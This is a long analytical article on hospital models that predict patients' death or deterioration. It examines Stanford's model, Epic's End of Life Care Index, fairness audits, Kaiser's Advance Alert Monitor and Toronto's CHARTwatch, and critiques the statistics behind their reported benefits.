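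In the randomized trial, a stepped-wedge study, oncologists started getting the emails and coaches in random order over six months. *Automated patient selection and care coaches to increase advance care planning* (Gensheimer, Teuteberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,372 visits by 1,825 patients. Doctors recorded a prognosis within 14 days of 2.9% of visits under the new routine, compared with 1.1% before it. The adjusted odds ratio was 4.3, but the unadjusted ratio from those percentages is about 2.7, and the absolute gain was fewer than two notes per hundred visits.

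That result looks far worse than the 27% in the earlier study, partly because the trial counted visits instead of patients. Patients averaged 3.5 visits each, and a doctor who has recorded a prognosis once has little reason to do it again. If every note concerned a different patient, 2.9% of visits would correspond to roughly 10% of patients. The main outcome also excluded the coaches' part of the conversation and measured only the part left to busy doctors. As at Penn, the emails, the list and the extra help started at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

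### Four years of upkeep

After four years of running the model, the Stanford team recommends watching the distribution of its predictions. If the median predicted survival suddenly falls from a few years to a few months, the cause is probably a software fault or a change in how the hospital codes its data. Slower drift is harder to see. A new treatment could help patients live longer while the model kept predicting the old, shorter survival, and its predictions would look normal.

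Finding that kind of error requires knowing which patients have died, but a hospital's records miss many deaths that happen elsewhere. Stanford supplements its records with data from the Social Security Administration, which are also incomplete. The team advises arranging for death data early, because hospital IT departments are overworked and slow to set up new data sources.

Patients who disappear from the records are also unlikely to be typical. In Gensheimer's comparison of the two models, the hospital lost track of 116 of the 1,399 patients within a year. The main analysis excluded them, while the paper's *Supplemental Results* included them and counted them as alive. The home-built model flagged 484 patients in the main analysis and 551 in the supplemental one, so it must have flagged 67 of the 116, or 58%, compared with 38% of the other patients. If the model was right about them,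 these patients were sicker than average. Some had probably died, and counting them as alive would make an accurate model seem to overestimate the risk of death.

Getting feedback from doctors also took some effort. A survey got few responses, and the team learned more by talking to clinicians and checking how they used the predictions. Doctors emailed useful comments once they knew whom to write to. A senior member of the IT department, who had seen a relative receive poor care at the end of life, gave the project substantial resources, and a council of patients and families gave advice.

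### When a planning conversation raises the predicted risk

The home-built model's inputs include 1123F, a procedure code for advance care planning. For 406 of the 1,399 patients, this code was among the five inputs that most worsened predicted survival, which was more often than old age was. The association presumably arose because doctors used to have planning conversations mainly with patients they thought were dying. But these conversations do not make patients sicker, and the programme aims to increase their number.

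Gensheimer does not test how this could affect the model, but some effects seem likely. Suppose the coaches begin reaching patients earlier, including many with years to live, and staff record the conversations with this code. Each patient's predicted survival would drop the next time the model ran, although her health had not changed. The model uses procedure codes from all past years, giving less weight to older ones, so its predictions for these patients could stay too pessimistic for a long time. Patients whose doctors never raised the subject would look healthier by comparison, even though they are the ones the programme most needs to find.

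Stanford's rules limit the harm from an inflated score, because a patient leaves the weekly list once a doctor has recorded her prognosis. But a patient who has spoken only to a coach could stay on the list with a higher predicted risk than before.

Retraining on newer records could make the problem worse. The code would then partly mark patients whom the old model had selected for a conversation, so the new model would be learning from the old one's predictions. Recalculating everyone's score without the code and seeing whose predictions changed would be a more direct check than looking for a rise in scores, which could have other causes.

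The code also makes the model's accuracy harder to test, because it carries some information about what the doctor already thinks. If the doctor is right, that information will improve the AUC, but it will do little to help find patients whose doctors have overlooked how ill they are.

### Epic's index on the same patients

Epic's index is a logistic regression that estimates any adult's risk of dying within a year from 46 inputs, such as age, blood tests, illnesses and medicines. It produces a score from 0 to 100, which Epic does not intend to be read as a percentage chance of death. Epic calls a score of 15 medium risk and 45 high risk. Doctors can add the score as a column in their patient lists. Only Epic's customers can see its description of the model, so when the index fails, it is hard for outsiders to work out why.

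Gensheimer compared the two models on people with metastatic cancer who had return visits at Stanford's cancer clinics in 2021 and 2022. Of the 1,283 patients whose one-year outcome was known, 297 died. The home-built model had no official threshold for high risk, so he chose one that flagged as many patients as Epic's did.

| Measure | Epic's index | Stanford's model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for death within a year | 0.73 | 0.82 |
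| Patients flagged | 484 | 484 |
| Flagged patients who died | 186 | about 223 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | about 46% |

The last figure for Stanford's model differs from the paper's positive predictive value of 65%, which is impossible because 65% of the 484 flagged patients is 315, and only 297 patients died. A sensitivity of 75% means the model flagged about 223 of the patients who died, which is 46% of the 484. The paper's specificity (the share of survivors a model correctly leaves unflagged) leads to the same answer. So does the supplementary analysis, in which about 220 of 551 flagged patients (40%) died. The article carries no correction. The home-built model still did better than Epic's, but its flags were right about 8 percentage points more often, rather than the 27 points implied by the published figures.

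Stanford's model had the advantage of being designed for people with metastatic cancer and trained on Stanford's own records, with nearly a hundred times as many inputs as Epic's. Gensheimer points out that it would not work well at another hospital. The comparison therefore shows what a hospital might gain by building its own model, if it has the staff, but not which model other hospitals should use.

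For hospitals that buy the index, the comparison with Epic's own figures is more worrying. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients, well above the 0.73 at Stanford. Part of the gap may come from the choice of patients. "Cancer patients" can include people whose small tumours have been removed, and a model can fairly easily rank their risk of death below that of people with advanced disease. When everyone has metastatic cancer, the model has to make finer distinctions, and Epic warns that the index does not include the cancer's stage. Diagnosis codes, which doctors enter by hand, also vary between hospitals.

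#### Tests at other hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found three outside tests of the index up to August 2025. One was the Stanford study. Another, of 871 hospital patients with cancer at Northwestern University, found an AUC of 0.71. The third, a much larger study of older adults in the southeastern United States, found an AUC of 0.82. The pooled AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests at three sites.

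The pooled figure means little for any one hospital because it averages two difficult groups of cancer patients with a general population. The individual results are more useful. The index's AUC was well below 0.86 in both cancer studies and below 0.89 among older adults generally. A somewhat lower AUC is expected in older adults because restricting a study to them removes some of the easiest comparisons, such as a healthy 30-year-old with a frail 90-year-old.

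The review also misreports the index's negative predictive value at Stanford as 54%, which would mean that nearly half the patients the index did not flag died within a year. In Gensheimer's results, 0.54 is the negative likelihood ratio. Of the unflagged patients, 14% died, so the negative predictive value was 86%.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues recommend that hospitals run Epic's models silently before using them, but switching a model on takes much less work. On April 23, 2026, a hospital system in Buffalo, New York, told its doctors that an Epic module called the Life Index would go live five days later. The module shows a patient's risk of death within a year and may be the End of Life Care Index under another name. *Coming Soon* (Filadora, Snyder and Donaldson, 2026) presents it as a way to identify patients who need palliative care, as part of a wider effort to shorten hospital stays,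 but gives doctors no figures on its accuracy, locally or elsewhere.

### A fairness audit using doctors' opinions

An overall AUC can hide poor performance in some groups of patients. To check for this, fairness auditors group patients by characteristics such as age, sex and race, then calculate the model's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration for each group. They also check whether death rates differ between groups, and whether any gap in the model's performance is larger than chance would explain.

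Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited Epic's index at Stanford and a second home-built model, this one for general hospital patients. To avoid waiting a year or more to find out who died, the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, a standard palliative care prompt known as the "surprise question". For primary care patients, who are generally healthier, they asked about two years. If the doctor would not be surprised, the audit counted the patient as someone the model should have flagged.

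#### How the audit worked

The team first calculated how many patients it needed answers for to get a reasonably precise estimate of calibration across all patients in each setting. It needed 176 in primary care, 66 in general hospital medicine and 19 in hospital cancer care. These targets did not account for estimating calibration within smaller groups, which requires far more patients.

The team messaged primary care doctors about up to five of their patients each, promised them chocolate, and got answers for 89% of the patients. The response rate in hospital medicine was 76%. Two oncologists, both co-authors of the study, answered for all the hospital cancer patients. None of the doctors knew the Epic scores, but they could see the home-built model's flag, and one of the oncologists sometimes looked at it when the patient had a rare cancer. This could have made the home-built model look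 more accurate than it was.

Next, the researchers matched the answers to the patients' scores and demographic records, losing about a quarter of the hospital answers for Epic's index and almost half for the home-built model. For the remaining patients, they calculated each model's performance overall and by group, including combinations such as Hispanic men. They measured calibration by dividing the number of patients whose deaths would not surprise a doctor by the number of deaths the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means doctors were more pessimistic than the model.

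| Setting and model | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Calibration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Hospital cancer care, Epic | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Hospital cancer care, home-built | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General hospital medicine, Epic | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General hospital medicine, home-built | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

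The audit used Epic's lower threshold in primary care and the higher one in the hospital. Doctors usually agreed with Epic's flags, but they would also have flagged many patients the index missed.

#### What the surprise question measures

A doctor may think a patient has only a one in five chance of dying and still not be surprised by the death. The positive predictive values in the table therefore show how often doctors agreed with a flag, which can be much higher than the share of flagged patients who die. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the question's sensitivity for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93%.

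The calibration ratios are even harder to interpret. In primary care, the audit compared a model of death within one year with doctors' answers to a question about two years, so a ratio above 1 was likely. The audit suggests that Epic's scores are far too low, but results based on actual deaths suggest the opposite. Among the patients in Gensheimer's study, the median Epic score was 31, and 23% died within a year, so anyone who misread the scores as percentages would have been too pessimistic. These hospital patients were sicker, which may explain some of the difference, but much of it could come from the audit's use of doctors' opinions in place of deaths.

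#### Hispanic patients with cancer

The clearest group difference was in hospital cancer care. Among Hispanic patients whose race was listed as "Other", doctors identified 22 as high risk. Epic's index flagged two of them (9%), compared with 27% of high-risk patients overall. It flagged none of the 13 men in this group, a result the researchers would have missed if they had looked at sex and ethnicity separately.

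The finding deserves a follow-up, but it rests on few cases and is less certain than it looks. An exact confidence interval for two out of 22 runs from about 1% to 29%, which includes the overall figure of 27%. For none out of 13, it runs from 0 to about 25%, just below the overall figure. Both intervals assume that each case is a different person, but the audit counted hospital stays, and some patients had several. The researchers also compared many groups, so a few striking gaps could have arisen by chance.

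The audit also cannot show whether the index underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because, among the cancer patients, doctors identified about the same share of each ethnic group as high-risk. In general hospital medicine, the shares differed: doctors would not have been surprised by the deaths of 18% of Hispanic patients listed as "Other", compared with 44% of patients overall and 68% of Asian patients. These differences could reflect real differences in age or illness, or bias. If doctors and a model both underestimate the risk for the same group, an audit based on doctors' opinions will not reveal the error.

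#### What the audit cost

The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time for each setting, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing data took 48 of those hours, while doctors needed only about nine to answer the questions and have their answers recorded. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat the audit in 75 hours, now that they have written the code. That is a modest amount of time for a model that scores every patient in a health system, though a small hospital without data scientists would find the audit harder.

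In a survey afterwards, all ten respondents said a model's performance by demographic group was relevant to deciding whether to use it, and eight cited poor demographic data as a barrier to regular audits. The respondents were co-authors of the study, so they were probably keener on audits than most hospital managers. Their worry about data is well founded, because earlier work at a Stanford clinic found that recorded race and ethnicity often differed from what patients reported. An audit that uses such records may put patients in the wrong groups and miss a real difference between those groups.

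### A larger audit using deaths

Erica Frechman and colleagues avoided most of these problems in 2025 by waiting to see who died. They tested Epic's index on 215,731 people aged 65 or over who lived at home or elsewhere in the community and used one health system, Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist. About 2.7% of them, or roughly 5,800 people, died within a year. The AUC of 0.82 cited earlier comes from this study.

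At the threshold of 45, the index flagged 23% of the patients who died, and 22% of flagged patients died. When the threshold was lowered to 15, the index flagged 57% of the patients who died, but only 12% of flagged patients died. A hospital using the lower threshold would have had to contact about 28,000 people, about 3,300 of whom would die within the year.

The model was less accurate in Frechman's study than in Epic's development data, even though these results look close to what Epic promised, a positive predictive value of 25% at the higher threshold and a sensitivity of around 50% at the lower one. Only about 1.5% of the patients in the development data died within a year. Deaths were more common in Frechman's study, so a model that sorted patients equally well would have reached a positive predictive value of about 38% at the higher threshold. The higher death rate made up for much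 of the loss in accuracy, so a hospital that checked only whether its flags were right as often as Epic promised would not have noticed the loss.

Frechman's study found that the index needs to be calibrated locally before it can give a patient's actual chance of dying, according to *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index* (2025), a summary by the IMPACT Collaboratory, a research network that supported her. A hospital can calibrate it by grouping past patients by score, counting how many in each group died, and fitting a curve that converts scores into risks. The curve has to be local because the same score can correspond to different risks in different places. Among patients who scored 45 or more, 22% of Frechman's older adults died, compared with 38% of Stanford's cancer patients.

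The audit also compared groups of patients and, according to the network's summary, found that the index performed best for older adults and for people with more contact with the health system. The age pattern was reversed among Stanford's cancer patients, where the AUC was 0.81 for those aged 60 or under and 0.70 for those aged 73 or over, so neither pattern can be assumed to hold at another hospital. The finding about contact makes sense because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and test results on file for a model to use. If they stay away because of cost or distance, the model will be less accurate for patients who already get less care.

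### What 32 patients cannot show

Only 32 of the patients in Gensheimer's main analysis were Black, too few to show whether Epic's index works as well for them as for white patients. The index's AUC was 0.75 for both groups, but the 95% confidence interval for Black patients runs from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.94, which would be excellent. For the 679 white patients, it runs from 0.71 to 0.79.

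If the 32 Black patients died at the same rate as everyone else, about seven of them died. Each death would account for a seventh of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, so ranking one of those seven patients badly could lower it by as much as 0.14. Sensitivity would also change by 14 percentage points with each death the model caught or missed. Estimating a sensitivity of about 63% to within 10 points either way requires roughly 90 deaths. At Stanford's death rate, that means nearly 400 Black patients, and a study with the same share of Black patients would need more than 15,000 people to include that many. In a study as large as Frechman's, even a group that made up 2% of the patients would have had more than 100 deaths.

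Even with more patients, some problems would not show up in the AUC, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If a model scored every Black patient 20 points too low, the AUC within that group would not change, but far fewer of them would cross the threshold for a conversation. Age alone could produce this kind of gap, because a model that weights age heavily will underestimate risk in a group whose members tend to become terminally ill younger. An audit therefore has to compare groups' sensitivity and calibration at the threshold the hospital uses.

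Even this can miss unequal treatment of similar patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, propose a way to look for it. Their software takes each patient in the largest group, finds other patients with nearly the same clinical profile, and calculates the difference between their predicted risks. It then averages these differences for each group:

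average difference for group g = (sum of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over matched pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk for a patient in the largest group, and pⱼ is the predicted risk for a similar patient in group g. If the average is higher for pairs involving Asian patients than for pairs of white patients, the model's predictions for similar patients are less consistent when one of them is Asian.

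Xu and colleagues found this pattern in a model of delirium after surgery, which they built using the records of 59,047 patients to demonstrate the method. The average difference was 4.5 percentage points larger for Asian patients than for white patients. The calculation ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the model scored Asian patients too high or too low. The auditors also have to decide what makes two patients similar, and they can match patients only on illnesses that appear in the records. If doctors miss heart failure more often in one group, some patients in that group will be matched with healthier people, and equal scores will look fair even though those patients' scores should be higher.

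## Kaiser Permanente and St. Michael's: warnings before death on the ward

Kaiser Permanente in Northern California and St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto use models that predict deterioration, mainly to prevent deaths by getting staff to the bedside before a patient on an ordinary ward collapses. Penn and Stanford use theirs to prepare patients for death weeks or months ahead. Kaiser and St. Michael's each built their own model and reported fewer deaths after adopting it. Kaiser's evidence is considerably stronger, mostly because of how it introduced the model and which deaths it counted.

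### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser's model estimates the chance that a patient on a ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe a logistic regression built on 649,418 hospitalizations from 2010 to 2013, about 3% of which involved such a death or transfer. Its inputs include vital signs, blood tests, other illnesses and how long the patient has been in hospital. It scores patients every hour, whereas Duke's model ran once a day and could take more than a day to score a new patient.

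Kaiser set the alert threshold at an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, so a patient who has just reached it will probably not deteriorate in that time. At this threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49% and produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Its AUC is 0.82. Because the warning comes hours ahead, staff don't have to respond as urgently as they would to a cardiac arrest, and they have time to check whether the alert makes sense.

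#### Nurses who screen the alerts

At Kaiser, a specially trained nurse monitors the scores remotely. Staff on the ward don't see the scores. When a patient reaches the threshold, the remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue plan may include moving the patient to intensive care. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital staff complete the agreed steps.

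Kaiser had first tried a simpler arrangement. From November 2013, clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see scores on a dashboard that updated every six hours. Kaiser then switched to hourly remote monitoring to spare ward staff from excessive alerts. Escobar and colleagues cite a study outside Kaiser that tested an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a points score based on vital signs. Nurses in that study largely ignored the alerts, and deaths did not fall.

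The arrangement is expensive to copy. Kaiser spreads the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Each hospital also has rapid response nurses on duty around the clock, with no regular patients. A single hospital could buy similar software and still be unable to staff the response.

#### The staggered rollout

Kaiser introduced the programme at its 19 other hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This resembled a stepped-wedge trial, except that Kaiser randomized the order only for the first three hospitals, where the most deaths and other poor outcomes were expected. It ordered the rest by geography and the availability of training teams. A fully randomized order is feasible for this kind of system, since Arabi and colleagues used one in a 2025 trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards (listed by Critical Care Reviews).

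The study compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the programme with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals still waiting for it. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the first hospital started. The comparison patients had no scores, so the researchers calculated them afterwards from stored records. They recalculated the intervention patients' scores too, to measure both groups in the same way.

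Patients reached the threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospitalizations that began on a ward. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals and for the general trend over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Admissions to intensive care also fell, so the programme does not seem to have saved lives simply by sending more people there.

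Escobar and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients who triggered an alert. They put the total at 520 deaths avoided a year, but their figures of three deaths avoided per 1,000 hospitalizations and 153,000 eligible hospitalizations a year give about 460. The total reaches 520 only if it also includes patients admitted directly to intensive care, whom the programme did not cover.

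Judging by the study's figures, about half of the patients who started on a ward and later died in hospital never reached the alert threshold. Some of those deaths were probably expected, but even with a successful alert programme, wards would need staff to notice patients the model missed.

#### What else could have lowered deaths

The death rate after an alert was lower at all 19 hospitals once the programme started. Oddly, the rate often fell most at hospitals where the programme had been running for only three or four months. It dropped from 23% to 9% at the seventeenth hospital to join, but by only four or five percentage points at the first three. Some of this is due to small numbers, since the seventeenth hospital had only 109 patients in the later period. The researchers also counted patients as alive if the study ended before their 30 days were up. Every hospital had the programme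 by then, so this rule made the intervention group look better.

The rule probably had little effect on the overall result. The study averaged about 1,000 alerted patients a month, so the rule would have affected roughly 1,000 of the 15,487 patients in the intervention group, and most of those 1,000 would have survived anyway. A separate survival analysis, which accounts for incomplete follow-up, gave almost the same estimate (0.83).

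A general improvement in Kaiser's hospitals is harder to rule out. If care had been getting better for everybody, deaths should also have fallen among patients who never triggered an alert. They barely fell (adjusted relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which suggests that the programme itself helped and that the extra attention to flagged patients did not harm the others. But intensive care admissions fell by 6% among unflagged patients, so something besides the alerts may have been changing.

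The researchers could not find out how the programme worked. They looked for differences in treatment, in how often nurses measured vital signs and in patients' resuscitation orders, but found none large enough to explain the result. They accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits the improvement partly to better workflows and closer collaboration between staff. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme as a whole helped patients, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from giving experienced nurses time to check on sick people.

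### CHARTwatch in Toronto

St. Michael's is an inner-city teaching hospital whose general medicine ward has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Its model, CHARTwatch, predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues built it from admissions between April 2011 and December 2019, using age, sex, vital signs and blood tests (*From compute to care*, 2022).

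The old records contained some impossible values, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a systolic blood pressure of 16,070. The team capped each measurement at its 1st and 99th percentiles. The software divides each patient's stay into six-hour windows and averages repeated readings within each one. It also records whether staff took each measurement in that window and how long ago they last took it, because nurses and doctors tend to test patients they are worried about more often.

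The model first scores each window with a regression built from connected straight-line segments, so that a fall in blood pressure, for example, can start to affect the score only below a certain level. A logistic regression then combines the current score with the patient's earlier ones to distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one who has been moderately ill all week. The team also tried neural networks, which performed about as well but needed more computing power.

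#### What the silent period exposed

The team began running CHARTwatch silently in November 2019 and planned to launch it in March 2020. During those months, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, with a more sensitive one that reported results differently. The team rescaled the new results so that the model could use them correctly. The live connection to medication records and nurses' notes was also unreliable, so the developers removed both from the model, and its accuracy did not fall.

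When the pandemic arrived, general medicine became the main unit for COVID-19 patients outside intensive care, and the hospital rearranged the ward, moved patients to other units and set up new teams. Software that looked for general medicine patients in the usual beds would have missed some of them and sent alerts to the wrong doctors. The team extended the silent period by six months to fix this, then started using the system with two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020. The whole system was running by October 20.

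The model's AUC was 0.76 in live use, close to the 0.79 it had in the silent period. Doctors had asked for a ratio of about two false alarms to every correct alert, and the developers chose a threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 40% in old records. In live use it was 27%, or nearly three false alarms for every correct alert, even though the team counted a move to palliative care or to the ward's higher-dependency beds as a correct prediction.

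#### Alerts to doctors, nurses and the palliative care team

When a patient becomes high-risk, CHARTwatch sends an alert straight to the phones carried by the medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. No remote nurse screens it first. Charge nurses also get an email twice a day listing every patient's risk group. They use it to assign the sickest patients to more experienced nurses and to avoid giving one nurse several high-risk patients.

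The hospital limits repeat alerts. After one alert, the software sends no more about that patient for 48 hours, and it sends another only if the patient's risk has dropped and risen again. In March 2022 the team also stopped the phone alerts for any patient who had already had five. The ward averaged 2.6 alerts a day for 84 patients, or one a day for every 32 patients, which is close to Kaiser's rate.

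After an alert, nurses are supposed to measure vital signs every four hours. They did so after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by the winter of 2021–22. The hospital had trained all the ward's nurses and doctors, so these rates may be near the best that staff on a busy ward can achieve with such a system.

Some high-risk patients are dying of an illness that intensive care cannot reverse, and some of them would not want it. Once a day, the palliative care team receives a list of patients who became high-risk for the first time in the past 24 hours. The team then asks each patient's doctor whether a consultation would help, and the doctor can decline. The choice between life-saving treatment and comfort care is not made by the alert. This is good clinical design, but it makes the hospital's main result harder to interpret.

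### The 2024 evaluation of CHARTwatch

*Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (Verma, Stukel and colleagues, 2024) compared general medicine admissions from November 2016 to June 2020 with those from November 2020 to June 2022. Of the 13,649 admissions, 4,023 were from the later period. The main outcome was death in hospital, excluding patients who were receiving palliative care when they died. The analysis also excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza.

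The researchers also looked at 8,470 admissions to the cardiology, kidney and lung units, where staff did not get alerts. They ran the model on those patients' records afterwards to see whom it would have flagged.

| Admissions | Non-palliative deaths before | Non-palliative deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, all | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
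| Comparison units, all | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| General medicine, high-risk | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison units, high-risk | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

The first row is the source of the 26% reduction reported in *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*, an announcement by Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs St. Michael's. In absolute terms, the rate fell by half a percentage point, or one fewer death for every 200 admissions. That is about 20 fewer deaths over the 19 months.

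The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, calculated that the result would lose statistical significance if only seven patients had had a different outcome. It also noted that four of the study's authors had co-invented CHARTwatch and could gain shares in Signal1, the start-up that acquired it. The podcast was not hostile to the product, and its guest led AI commercialization at Unity Health.

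#### Did general medicine improve more than the other units?

It is tempting to read the table as showing that deaths fell where staff got alerts and did not fall elsewhere, because the first result is just about significant and the second is not. But deaths also fell slightly on the comparison units, and the estimate there is so imprecise that the true fall could have been as large as on general medicine. To find out whether the alerts made a difference, the researchers had to compare the two changes directly. This is called a difference-in-differences analysis, and with relative risks it amounts to a division:

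relative effect of the alerts = relative risk on general medicine ÷ relative risk on the comparison units

Using the figures in the table, this is 0.74 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.83. Verma and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for differences between patients, is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24. That interval is consistent with the alerts halving non-palliative deaths, having no effect or increasing them by about a quarter. The study was too small to show whether general medicine improved more than the other units, because the comparison units had fewer than 200 non-palliative deaths over both periods.

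The results for high-risk patients are more encouraging. Their deaths fell by about three percentage points on general medicine and hardly at all elsewhere, as expected if the warnings worked, though both estimates are again imprecise. The high-risk groups in the two periods may also not be comparable. In Unity Health Toronto's figures, 17% of general medicine admissions became high-risk in the earlier period (1,656 of 9,626) and 12% in the later one (482 of 4,023). Early treatment may have stopped some patients from reaching the threshold, but the later patients may instead have been healthier to begin with, or the model may have scored them differently. The researchers weighted the data to balance the two periods, but weighting can only balance recorded characteristics.

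#### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after comparison can show how much deaths changed, and it can give an early warning if they rise sharply after a new system is introduced. But as at Duke, other things may have changed between the two periods, and deaths may already have been falling. Escobar and colleagues mention a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which deaths were already falling before the hospitals introduced rapid response systems. Anyone comparing only the years before and after would have credited the new systems with the whole fall.

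This weakness is widespread in research on hospital warning scores. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) noted in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that most earlier studies of electronic scores used a before-and-after design. That design is still common. In July 2026, researchers reported that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals began using a score from Epic, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

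Comparing patients whose doctors responded to an alert with patients whose doctors didn't would be a worse way to measure the alert's effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 18.7% fewer deaths when staff confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours. As with the planning conversations at Duke, the patients who got a prompt response may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as by being on a better-staffed shift.

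The pandemic is the obvious alternative explanation for the Toronto results. Almost nobody came in with influenza during the later period, and people with other illnesses may have avoided the hospital or arrived sicker. Comparing general medicine with other units accounts for this only if outcomes in both would have changed in the same way without the alerts. That is doubtful, because general medicine took most of the COVID-19 patients and was reorganized the most. Excluding those patients from the analysis does not remove the effects that changes in beds and staff had on everyone else on the ward.

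#### Why it matters which deaths count

Counting only non-palliative deaths makes sense because patients who have chosen comfort care are expected to die, and their deaths do not mean the warning system failed. Including these deaths would add many events that the alerts were never meant to prevent, and might hide a real benefit for other patients.

CHARTwatch can lower the non-palliative death rate without preventing any deaths, by changing who receives palliative care. Suppose 21 of every 1,000 patients die without palliative care. If the daily email leads doctors to refer five of them to palliative care before they die, the rate falls from 2.1% to 1.6%, the same fall as in the study. On the study's ward, this would have taken about one extra referral a month, and the palliative care team was receiving the names of about 25 of the study's patients a month.

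This could happen without anyone manipulating the figures. The extra referrals might be excellent care, and a patient who dies comfortably instead of during a resuscitation attempt she never wanted has benefited from the system. But she still died, and most people who read the headline of a 26% fall in unanticipated deaths would think that patients like her had survived.

Canadian hospital statistics have been affected in this way before. Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox (2012) examined more than 12.5 million hospital cases from the years around when Canada first published hospitals' standardized death ratios, which compare actual deaths with expected ones. After publication, the national ratio fell while hospitals coded far more patients as palliative, which excluded them from the ratio. Chong and colleagues concluded that the coding had probably contributed to the drop, and that including the palliative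 cases would have made the drop at least modestly smaller.

Kaiser avoided this problem by counting every death within 30 days of an alert, whatever care patients were receiving and wherever they died. Its programme also seems to have increased the use of palliative care, since patients with an alert were less likely to die without a referral, but deaths after a referral still counted. Deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days both fell by 4.6 percentage points before adjustment, so the fall in hospital deaths was not simply due to patients dying elsewhere.

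#### Effects on different groups of patients

A later study of the same ward, by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025), divided CHARTwatch's patients by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. As summarized in *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*, it found no significant change in overall deaths or in transfers to intensive care in any group. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real reduction, but it gives no reason to worry less about relabelling.

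The model's sensitivity was similar across the groups. Its false-positive rate was higher among the oldest patients, who would therefore have had more unnecessary alerts. Records of race and language were missing or unreliable, so the researchers used the make-up of patients' neighbourhoods instead. They could therefore learn little about how the model performs for individual patients.

The largest change was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Colacci and colleagues' results fit the view that a standard response to alerts led doctors to ask questions they had neglected to ask homeless patients. An order can record a wish for resuscitation as well as a refusal, so the increase does not show that doctors were giving up on these patients.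 A hospital would still want to know what the orders were and how the conversations went, because many homeless people have no relative at the bedside to speak for them.

### Randomized trials of other warning systems

Nurses at St. Joseph's Health Centre, another Unity Health hospital, also use CHARTwatch, which Verma and colleagues tested on a ward at St. Michael's. One of the nurses told Unity Health that she could remember only one transfer to intensive care since her hospital began using it. The SGEM discussed whether an emergency department should adopt CHARTwatch and recommended a randomized trial at several hospitals first.

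One hospital could not easily run such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2.1% to 1.6%, researchers would need about 23,000 admissions, nearly six years' worth on the St. Michael's ward. They would need more if they randomized whole medical teams, because patients with the same doctors tend to have similar outcomes. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or intensive care admissions. That trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths.

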